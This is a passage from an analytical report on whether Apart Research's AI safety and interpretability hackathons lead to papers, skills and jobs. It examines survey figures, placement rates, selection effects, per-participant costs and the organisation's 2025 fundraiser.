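The delay between a sprint and a paper also lowers the ratio. Even the two fast projects from November 2022 took five or six months, so reports from the latest sprints could not have become papers before Apart counted them. The effect is larger when the events are growing. The rate for older entries could be well above 4.5%, but calculating it requires knowing which entry each paper came from.

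The papers also differ in how hard it was to get them accepted. Apart says that participants in its Studio have often published their research proposals directly as NeurIPS workshop papers. Acceptance at a workshop shows that a few reviewers found the idea worth discussing. By contrast, *DarkBench*, a test for manipulative behaviour in chatbots, was among the top 1.8% of papers accepted at ICLR 2025. It isn't an interpretability paper, and neither are many of the others, since most of Apart's events were about other subjects.

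It is hard to say how many later interpretability papers began at a sprint. *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, by Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez, is a well-known example of this difficulty. In November 2025, Apart Research credited Quirke with five papers since he came to the programme from a career in IT, but did not link any of them to a particular sprint entry. Thaman and colleagues trained a transformer on addition at the mid-2023 sprint, which shows that the subject was popular there but doesn't establish that one project grew out of another.

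Apart's figures are more useful for estimating what a paper costs. In 2025 it told donors that $5,000 would support one fellow and that $100,000 would pay for four papers, or $25,000 each. These figures are consistent, since 105 fellows had produced 22 papers, or almost five fellows per paper. The full cost is higher. Apart asked for $954,800 for a year in which it hoped to publish 10 to 15 papers, or $64,000 to $95,000 per paper, though the money would also have paid for the sprints and for help with careers. Most of the expense of a paper comes after the weekend, since Apart put the cost of a whole hackathon for more than 300 people at about $12,500.

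### How often ordinary hackathon projects continue

At most hackathons, people build software instead of studying neural networks, and researchers have measured what happens to these projects in several ways.

A case study in *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events* (2019) followed five teams from Microsoft's 2017 company hackathon. About 70% of the participants wanted to continue their projects, but when the researchers interviewed the teams again in November, more than three months later, only two of the five projects were due to continue within the company. Besides willing people, a project needed to fit an existing product, meet a market need, and find resources and internal support.

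Two out of five is far higher than two papers from 49 entries, but the rates aren't comparable. Five teams are a tiny sample from an event with 1,800 projects at Microsoft's headquarters alone, and the researchers chose them partly for how closely their projects related to the members' jobs. A company can also keep working on a prototype without convincing outside reviewers that it contains anything new.

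Other researchers study code, and may count a project as continued if people keep changing the code in its original repository, the online folder where the team stored it. *The Secret Life of Hackathon Code* (2021) instead looked for the code in other people's projects, so a project could count as continued even after its team had abandoned it. The study's 9.14% figure is the share of the projects' code that teams created during the event, not the share of projects that continued. *One-off Events?* (2022) went beyond code by asking participants whether they had reused ideas from the hackathon and whether they intended to keep working on the project.

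The number of interpretability sprint projects that count as continued depends heavily on the definition. Foote's project would count under almost any of these definitions. Miller and Neo's would count if a detailed blog post is enough, but not if a peer-reviewed paper is required. Teams that used a weekend's idea in their next project could be counted only through a survey, and nobody has published one for the 49 entries.

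A low rate may also be normal for the format. *How to organize an in-person, online or hybrid hackathon* (2020), a planning guide, warns that most participants may not want to continue or may soon lose interest, and that prizes motivate them only briefly. It recommends finding and supporting the few who do want to continue, which is close to what Apart does. *The Future of Hackathon Research and Practice* (Falk, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) includes in its definition of a hackathon the possibility that a team finishes with nothing to show.

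In the Microsoft study, no original team member was going to work on either of the continued projects, though one group leader was trying to stay involved. By contrast, Foote, Hoelscher-Obermaier and Persson, whose work began in the two sprint projects that became papers, all stayed with their ideas and became lead authors.

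## Whether participants gained skills and careers or were already on that path

Few weekend projects became papers, but a sprint could still be worthwhile if it taught people to do research or helped them find research jobs. The organisers' surveys provide the broadest evidence because they include people who never published.

### What the surveys measured

After the November 2022 weekend, 28 people answered a survey. On average, they put their chance of working on interpretability at 52.5% before the event and 60% after it. They rated their likelihood of sharing the event with friends interested in AI safety at an average of 9 out of 10.

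Both percentages come from a survey the organisers ran after the event, so respondents probably had to recall what they would have said on Friday. Those who enjoyed the weekend may have remembered being less committed beforehand than they were. Even so, the starting average was above 50%, so many respondents must already have been seriously considering work in the field.

About 70 people had worked on the entries, which means that at least 42 of them didn't answer. If those 42 did not change their minds at all, the average gain among everyone who submitted was:

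(28 × 7.5 + 42 × 0) / 70 = 3 points

If each of the 42 non-respondents had become 5 points less likely to work on interpretability, the average gain across all 70 participants would have been zero. People who liked the weekend are more likely to fill in a survey about it, so the true gain was probably below 7.5 points, by an unknown amount. The average could also hide large differences between people. Three respondents who each gained 70 points would account for the whole increase if the other 25 did not change.

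Apart Research's later figures cover more events in less detail. In a mid-2023 application, after 13 hackathons with more than 900 participants, Apart reported an average increase of 9.15% in participants' stated chance of a career in AI safety. In an early 2024 application, after 19 sprints with 1,248 participants, it gave the same number in percentage points. The average is unlikely to have stayed the same to two decimal places after six more events, so Apart probably reused the earlier result. Neither application gives the number of respondents.

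Apart updated its recommendation score from 8.7 to 8.6 out of 10. It called this a net promoter score, but the figure is an average rating. A true net promoter score is the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below, and ranges from −100 to 100. Among ten answers, six 9s and four 8s average 8.6 and give a net promoter score of 60, while three 10s and seven 8s also average 8.6 but give a score of 30, so readers can't compare Apart's figure with the net promoter scores that other organisations publish.

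Apart also reported that 80% of participants rated the weekend at least twice as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. That rating depends heavily on the alternative. A participant who would have rested and one who would have worked through a transformer course could both answer "twice", but the second would be claiming much more about the sprint.

In 2026, the local organiser of the Bogotá hub reported that 16 of the 33 people who turned up answered Apart's survey after the sprint, and nine answered a shorter one about the hub. Thirteen attendees had also answered a survey before the event. Only two of them had ever published AI safety work, and nine had at most taken a course or read about the field. This is fairly good evidence that the hub reached newcomers, even though the other 20 attendees didn't answer that survey.

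None of these surveys tested skill. A participant can leave a sprint determined to work on interpretability without knowing how to choose a comparison prompt for activation patching.

### Signs of learning

Entries are more direct evidence of what participants could do. At the mid-2023 sprint, Quirke tried to explain how a one-layer transformer learns to add five-digit numbers (*Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition*, 2023). Nanda and colleagues had found that performance on each digit of the answer improves suddenly at a different point in training, in an order that varies from run to run.

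Philip Quirke, who worked alone, suggested that the model learns a few simple tasks separately, including adding the two digits in a column without any carry and detecting whether they force a carry into the next column. The model also has to detect when the digits add up to 9, because a carry from the previous column will then pass through to the next one. Quirke estimated that in most columns, adding the digits without carries would give the right answer half the time. Handling direct carries would add 45 percentage points, and handling the 9s would add the last 5.

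His arithmetic is right for random digits in columns far enough to the left. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to 10 or more and force a carry. Another ten add up to 9, and they pass on a carry about half the time, which accounts for the remaining 5%.

The weekend gave Quirke practice in forming a testable hypothesis about how the model works, but not in testing it. He proposed experiments, such as finding the neurons that activate most strongly when every column carries, setting them to zero and checking whether the carries disappear. He wrote that he had run none of them because of time pressure and his limited knowledge of neural network analysis and the TransformerLens library.

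*Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke's paper with Fazl Barez, very likely began with his entry. If so, he learned to do the experimental work after the sprint, with a much more experienced co-author.

Two other participants describe something similar in testimonials that Apart Research chose. One, a fellow quoted in early 2024, arrived knowing little about AI, made only a little progress, and called the hackathon "a tough weekend". Positive feedback from the moderators helped, and the person went on to Apart's fellowship and praised it warmly. The other, an undergraduate fellow, credited Apart with helping to turn a rough hackathon submission into a conference paper.

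The Bogotá results are some evidence that mentoring during the weekend helps. Six of the hub's 11 entries ranked in the top fifth of the event's 216 entries, compared with 24 of the 118 entries (20%) from the other 16 hubs. The organiser believed that Bogotá was the only hub with expert mentors available throughout. But Bogotá, where 179 people had applied, may have attracted stronger teams, and it may also have helped that many participants worked late into the night in a rented house. A mentor can also improve a report without making its authors better at research.

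Nanda's *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025) gives a reason to expect that people learn something from short projects. He advises beginners to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. He thinks people learn quickly when they get quick feedback. A beginner may see within minutes that an experiment's plot makes no sense, but may need months to find out whether a research question was worth pursuing. In reply to a reader, Nanda also wrote that a weekend on a small project would teach people more about whether they want to do this research than a lot of reading and thinking.

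A sprint only partly fits this advice. It provides one short project, while Nanda recommends doing a series of them and spending at least an hour after each working out what went wrong. He tells beginners not to worry yet about choosing the best project or producing anything public, but a sprint team has to write a report by Sunday and may be competing for a prize. He also warns against grasping at weak evidence for a positive result, which is very tempting when a team has a few hours left and nothing else to submit.

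Nanda thinks a good mentor greatly speeds up progress, and when he started supervising, he was surprised by how much a weekly check-in helped. He says people new to interpretability can often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months under his supervision at MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. That is far more than most sprint participants achieve, though MATS also selects its participants and has them work full-time.

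Nanda's guide offers advice from an experienced supervisor but doesn't measure what sprint participants learned. He noticed a striking improvement in his MATS scholars over six months and attributed a good part of it to better language models for coding. Such tools also make participants' learning harder to measure, since later sprint entries may be better than earlier ones more because of improved tools than improved skills.

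### How many participants found jobs

In November 2025, Apart Research counted 30 placements at more than 20 organisations. More than 5,000 people had participated by then, and 105 of them had become fellows. The placement rate is about 29% when measured against fellows and under 0.6% when measured against all participants.

| Group | People | Placement rate | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
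| All participants | Over 5,000 | About 0.6% | Nobody attended twice |
| People who submitted an entry | About 1,360 | About 2% | Teams averaged 2.8 people, as in November 2022, nobody entered twice, and everyone placed had submitted something |
| Studio participants and fellows | Up to 150 | 20% or more | Everyone placed had reached the Studio or the Fellowship |
| Fellows | 105 | 29% | Everyone placed had been a fellow |

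The lowest rate is probably an underestimate, because many people attend more than one sprint and some had only just taken part. Apart published its figures on the weekend of its largest hackathon, which had more than 1,000 participants. If the total includes them, about a fifth of all participants had not had time to find a job. The rate for fellows is too high if even a few of the 30 people found work after a sprint without going through the Fellowship.

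The number of placements is also uncertain and could be well above 30. Apart says it collected limited data on participants at local sites, and that organisers in Paris, at Georgia Tech and elsewhere had told it about several more career changes. In the comments on Apart Research's 2023 application, Esben Kran wrote that the team had not had the capacity to follow everyone's career.

However, Apart Research may count jobs that others would not. The employers it listed in 2025 included METR, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but also the AI security company HiddenLayer and an organisation called AIforAnimals. Four of the placements were at Martian, which co-hosted the router interpretability weekend. Apart listed places on training programmes separately, so the 30 probably doesn't include people who only went on to another course.

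The placements offer a rough check on participants' predictions about themselves. If the average shift of 9.15 percentage points were accurate for all 1,248 people in Apart's first 19 sprints, about 114 more of them would end up working on AI safety than if they had never attended. Nearly two years later, Apart knew of 30 placements from all its events, including people who would have found such work anyway. Missing data, repeat attendance and slow career changes could explain some of the difference, and participants may have had unpaid or part-time work in mind. Even so, treating their answers as forecasts would be unwise.

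### Five people from the interpretability sprints

The people whose careers are easiest to trace are mostly prize winners, so they aren't typical. Their histories are useful mainly for seeing what they had done before the event and who else had helped them. A dash in the table marks missing information.

| Person | Sprint | Education and earlier work | Other training | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
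| Philip Quirke | Mid-2023 | Software architect, developer and manager | Help from Apart after the sprint | Research project manager at FAR.AI, then at Martian |
| Clement Neo | January 2023 | – | Research internship at Oxford | Researcher at the Singapore AI Safety Institute |
| Chris Mathwin | November 2022 and January 2023 | – | MATS | Interpretability research |
| Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier | November 2022 | PhD in quantum optics, AI engineer at start-ups | PIBBSS fellowship (date unknown) | Research director at Apart |
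| Alex Foote | November 2022 | Master's degree | Apart's fellowship | Data scientist in early 2024, possibly his job before the sprint too |

Quirke's case is the best evidence of a real change. According to Apart Research, he had no AI experience when he arrived but later secured $90,000 in grants, and he called his time there a "transformation". Apart benefits from telling such a story, but Quirke described his limited knowledge in his sprint entry, before he had any success.

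According to his profile at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, Philip Quirke had already worked at several start-ups and large companies and managed teams of up to 30 people. His job at FAR.AI was to manage research projects, so his earlier career may have helped him get it as much as his interpretability papers did.

Neo studied the " an" neuron before he joined the Singapore AI Safety Institute. By 2025, Apart Research listed him as a part-time research assistant who had also interned at Oxford and worked as a research engineer at the institute. That September he explained interpretability to students at Nanyang Technological University (NTU, *TAISP Talk on Mechanistic Interpretability with Clement Neo*, 2025). The January sprint gave him a result he could show people, but we can't say how much it changed his path without knowing what he had done before.

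Mathwin entered two sprints within about ten weeks, so he was probably already committed to interpretability by the second. He went on to MATS, where he worked on a new kind of attention layer meant to be easier to interpret, and he contributed to a workshop paper on transformers that solve mazes. Months of supervised work at MATS probably taught him more than two weekends did, but the sprints may have helped him get in. Kran wrote in 2023 that participants consistently used their hackathon projects in applications to other programmes.

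Hoelscher-Obermaier was a trained scientist before he entered a sprint. He won a prize in November 2022 and by early 2024 had become co-director of Apart, the organiser. Kran's 2023 comment lists Apart among the employers of people who had gone through its programmes. If Apart's later count of placements includes its own staff, some of those placements depended directly on Apart's funding.

Some of the success stories are also connected. According to the conference index entry *Clement Neo*, Quirke and Neo wrote a 2025 paper with four other people on TinySQL, a set of artificial database queries for interpretability research. One of the four was Luke Marks, who estimates that Apart's fellowship saved him one and a half to two years in his career. A network of people who go on working together may itself be a benefit of the sprints, but it also means that Apart's best-known alumni are not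 entirely separate pieces of evidence, because some of them helped one another.

### Selection or training

A programme can have successful alumni without teaching them anything. Suppose 1,000 people take part in sprints and 50 of them would find AI safety jobs anyway. If the organisers are good at recognising talent, the 100 people they choose as fellows might include 20 of those 50. The fellows' success rate would then be 20%, compared with about 3% for everyone else, even if the Fellowship had no effect.

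Apart Research's process selects people in this way at several stages. Those who sign up are already interested, many drop out before submitting anything, and Apart's staff then choose who continues. In 2025, Apart wrote that most participants were graduate students or further along, and that about 30% to 40% were mid-career technical people. Many participants therefore arrive with skills that a research organisation might want.

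Apart's effect on fellows' job prospects depends on how often similar people find jobs without its help. If 20% did, then 21 of the 105 fellows would have found jobs anyway, and Apart could take credit for at most nine of the 30 placements. If 5% did, it could take credit for about 25. Apart has not published a comparison of fellows with similar people who weren't fellows. It could make one by following up teams that narrowly missed a place in the Studio and teams that narrowly got in.

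Even if most of the effect is selection, a sprint can still help by finding people whom employers would have overlooked. Sami Jawhar, for example, was a serial entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics when he entered a 2024 weekend sprint that Apart Research ran with METR on a subject other than interpretability. METR later hired him, largely because of his hackathon project, according to Apart Research. He may have learned little about building things that weekend, but METR saw his work and might never have met him otherwise.

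Renan Araujo, the funder who had run a hackathon for Condor Camp, gave a similar example from outside Apart's staff. A former camp participant who was not working on AI governance at the time led a team at the hackathon and won an honorary prize. The person then used the project to get into a fellowship run by CHERI, a Swiss research programme on existential risk. The sprint seems to have brought this person back to the field. But Condor Camp had found them first and CHERI provided the longer training, so three organisations could each count the same career as a success.

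Other programmes might have found some sprint participants anyway. Nanda says that many newcomers to interpretability spend a weekend on a small project for their MATS application, so someone who missed a sprint could show the same ability by applying to MATS. This works less well for people who don't know MATS exists or can't leave a job for several months to attend. Sprints are most likely to make a difference for these people, which is an argument for holding them in cities with few other programmes.

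The field gains little if a sprint participant gets a job that would otherwise have gone to an almost equally good applicant. It gains more if good applicants are scarce, or if the participant creates something new. Apart's alumni include two founders, Cameron Tice of Geodesic Research and Zainab Ali Majid of Asymmetric Security, who both give Apart much of the credit for their change of direction.

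### What the events cost

In November 2025, Apart Research estimated that a hackathon costs at most $42 per participant ($12,500 for at least 300 people), a place in the Studio about $1,000, and support for a fellow about $5,000. Partners would add free computing worth at least as much for each Studio place and each fellow. These figures were averages from recent groups, and Apart expected an extra participant in an existing group to cost much less.

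Other budgets and grants imply a wide range of costs for one event.

| Figure | Events | Amount | Amount per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's earlier grants | 4 | $130,050 | $32,500 |
| Apart's 2023 application | 5 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Open Philanthropy's January 2025 grant | 12, if it covered a year of monthly events | $161,280 | $13,400 |
| Apart's mid-2025 fundraiser | 3 | $50,000 | $16,700 |
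| Apart's November 2025 estimate | 1 | $12,500 | $12,500 |

The earlier grants from Open Philanthropy may also have helped build the organisation. In the 2023 application, $35,000 of the $50,000 was for a project manager, and the events had $10,000 in prizes in total. The other figures also depend on how much staff time Apart included.

Apart's central budget doesn't always show what a local site spends. The Bogotá hub cost about $3,430, or $104 for each of its 33 attendees, mostly for food, the house and equipment. Apart paid about $3,030 of this. If it had given all 17 hubs the same amount, local grants alone would have totalled more than $50,000. The organiser worked unpaid alongside a full-time job and considered organisers' time the main limit on what the hub could do.

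Participants also work unpaid. If 300 people each work for 17 hours, the average at Apart's early language-model hackathon, they spend 5,100 hours on their projects, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Much of this time might otherwise have been leisure, but at $25 an hour, all 5,100 hours would be worth about $127,500, ten times the stated cost of the event.

The cost per placement is harder to estimate. About one participant in 48 has become a fellow, so sprint spending comes to roughly $2,000 per fellow. Adding $1,000 for the Studio and $5,000 for the Fellowship brings the total to $8,000. If 29% of fellows found jobs, each placement cost about $28,000.

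Dividing Apart's total income by its number of placements gives a higher figure. In mid-2025, Apart Research reported that it had raised about $680,000 in the previous 12 months. It had made 26 placements in two and a half years, or about ten a year, which works out at about $65,000 each. That money also paid for research papers and other work, so the placements alone cost less than this. Both estimates assume that none of these people would have found such a job without Apart. If half of them would have, the cost of each additional placement doubles.

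### The 2025 fundraiser

In 2025 Apart came close to running out of money. It expected its funding to end in June and asked the public for $954,800 to operate for a year with the equivalent of eight full-time staff. It said it needed at least $238,700 to keep its events and research going for three months.

The sprints still had some support from funders. In January, Open Philanthropy had recommended the $161,280 grant for monthly hackathons, according to Good Ventures' *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2025)* (2025). But Apart Research had hoped for more from Open Philanthropy, and complained that its staff had engaged little with Apart's applications. Apart also said that the Long-Term Future Fund, itself short of money, had rejected its request as too large. The January grant suggests that Open Philanthropy was more willing to pay for weekend events than for everything else Apart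 wanted to do.

Apart also blamed its own planning. It had expanded assuming its income would keep growing as it had from 2022 to 2024, and had relied too much on past results to predict funders' decisions. It was surprised by how much anecdotes mattered and thought it had used too few in its applications. Apart made up for this in its campaign by putting 36 testimonials on the donation page. That may have been good fundraising, but it gives an organisation with little money a reason to collect more success stories before it pays for a careful study of the other participants.

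During the campaign, Apart Research announced that Kran had become chairman and interim chief executive, and that he and the board were looking for a permanent replacement. He was also building Seldon, a for-profit sister organisation that works on AI security. The team planned to hold sprints more often and reorganise its other work. By November, Apart had about four full-time staff, half the number it had budgeted for, and had run five hackathons since June. It said it had more qualified applicants than it could support and was trying to keep better track of what happened to people from its local sites.
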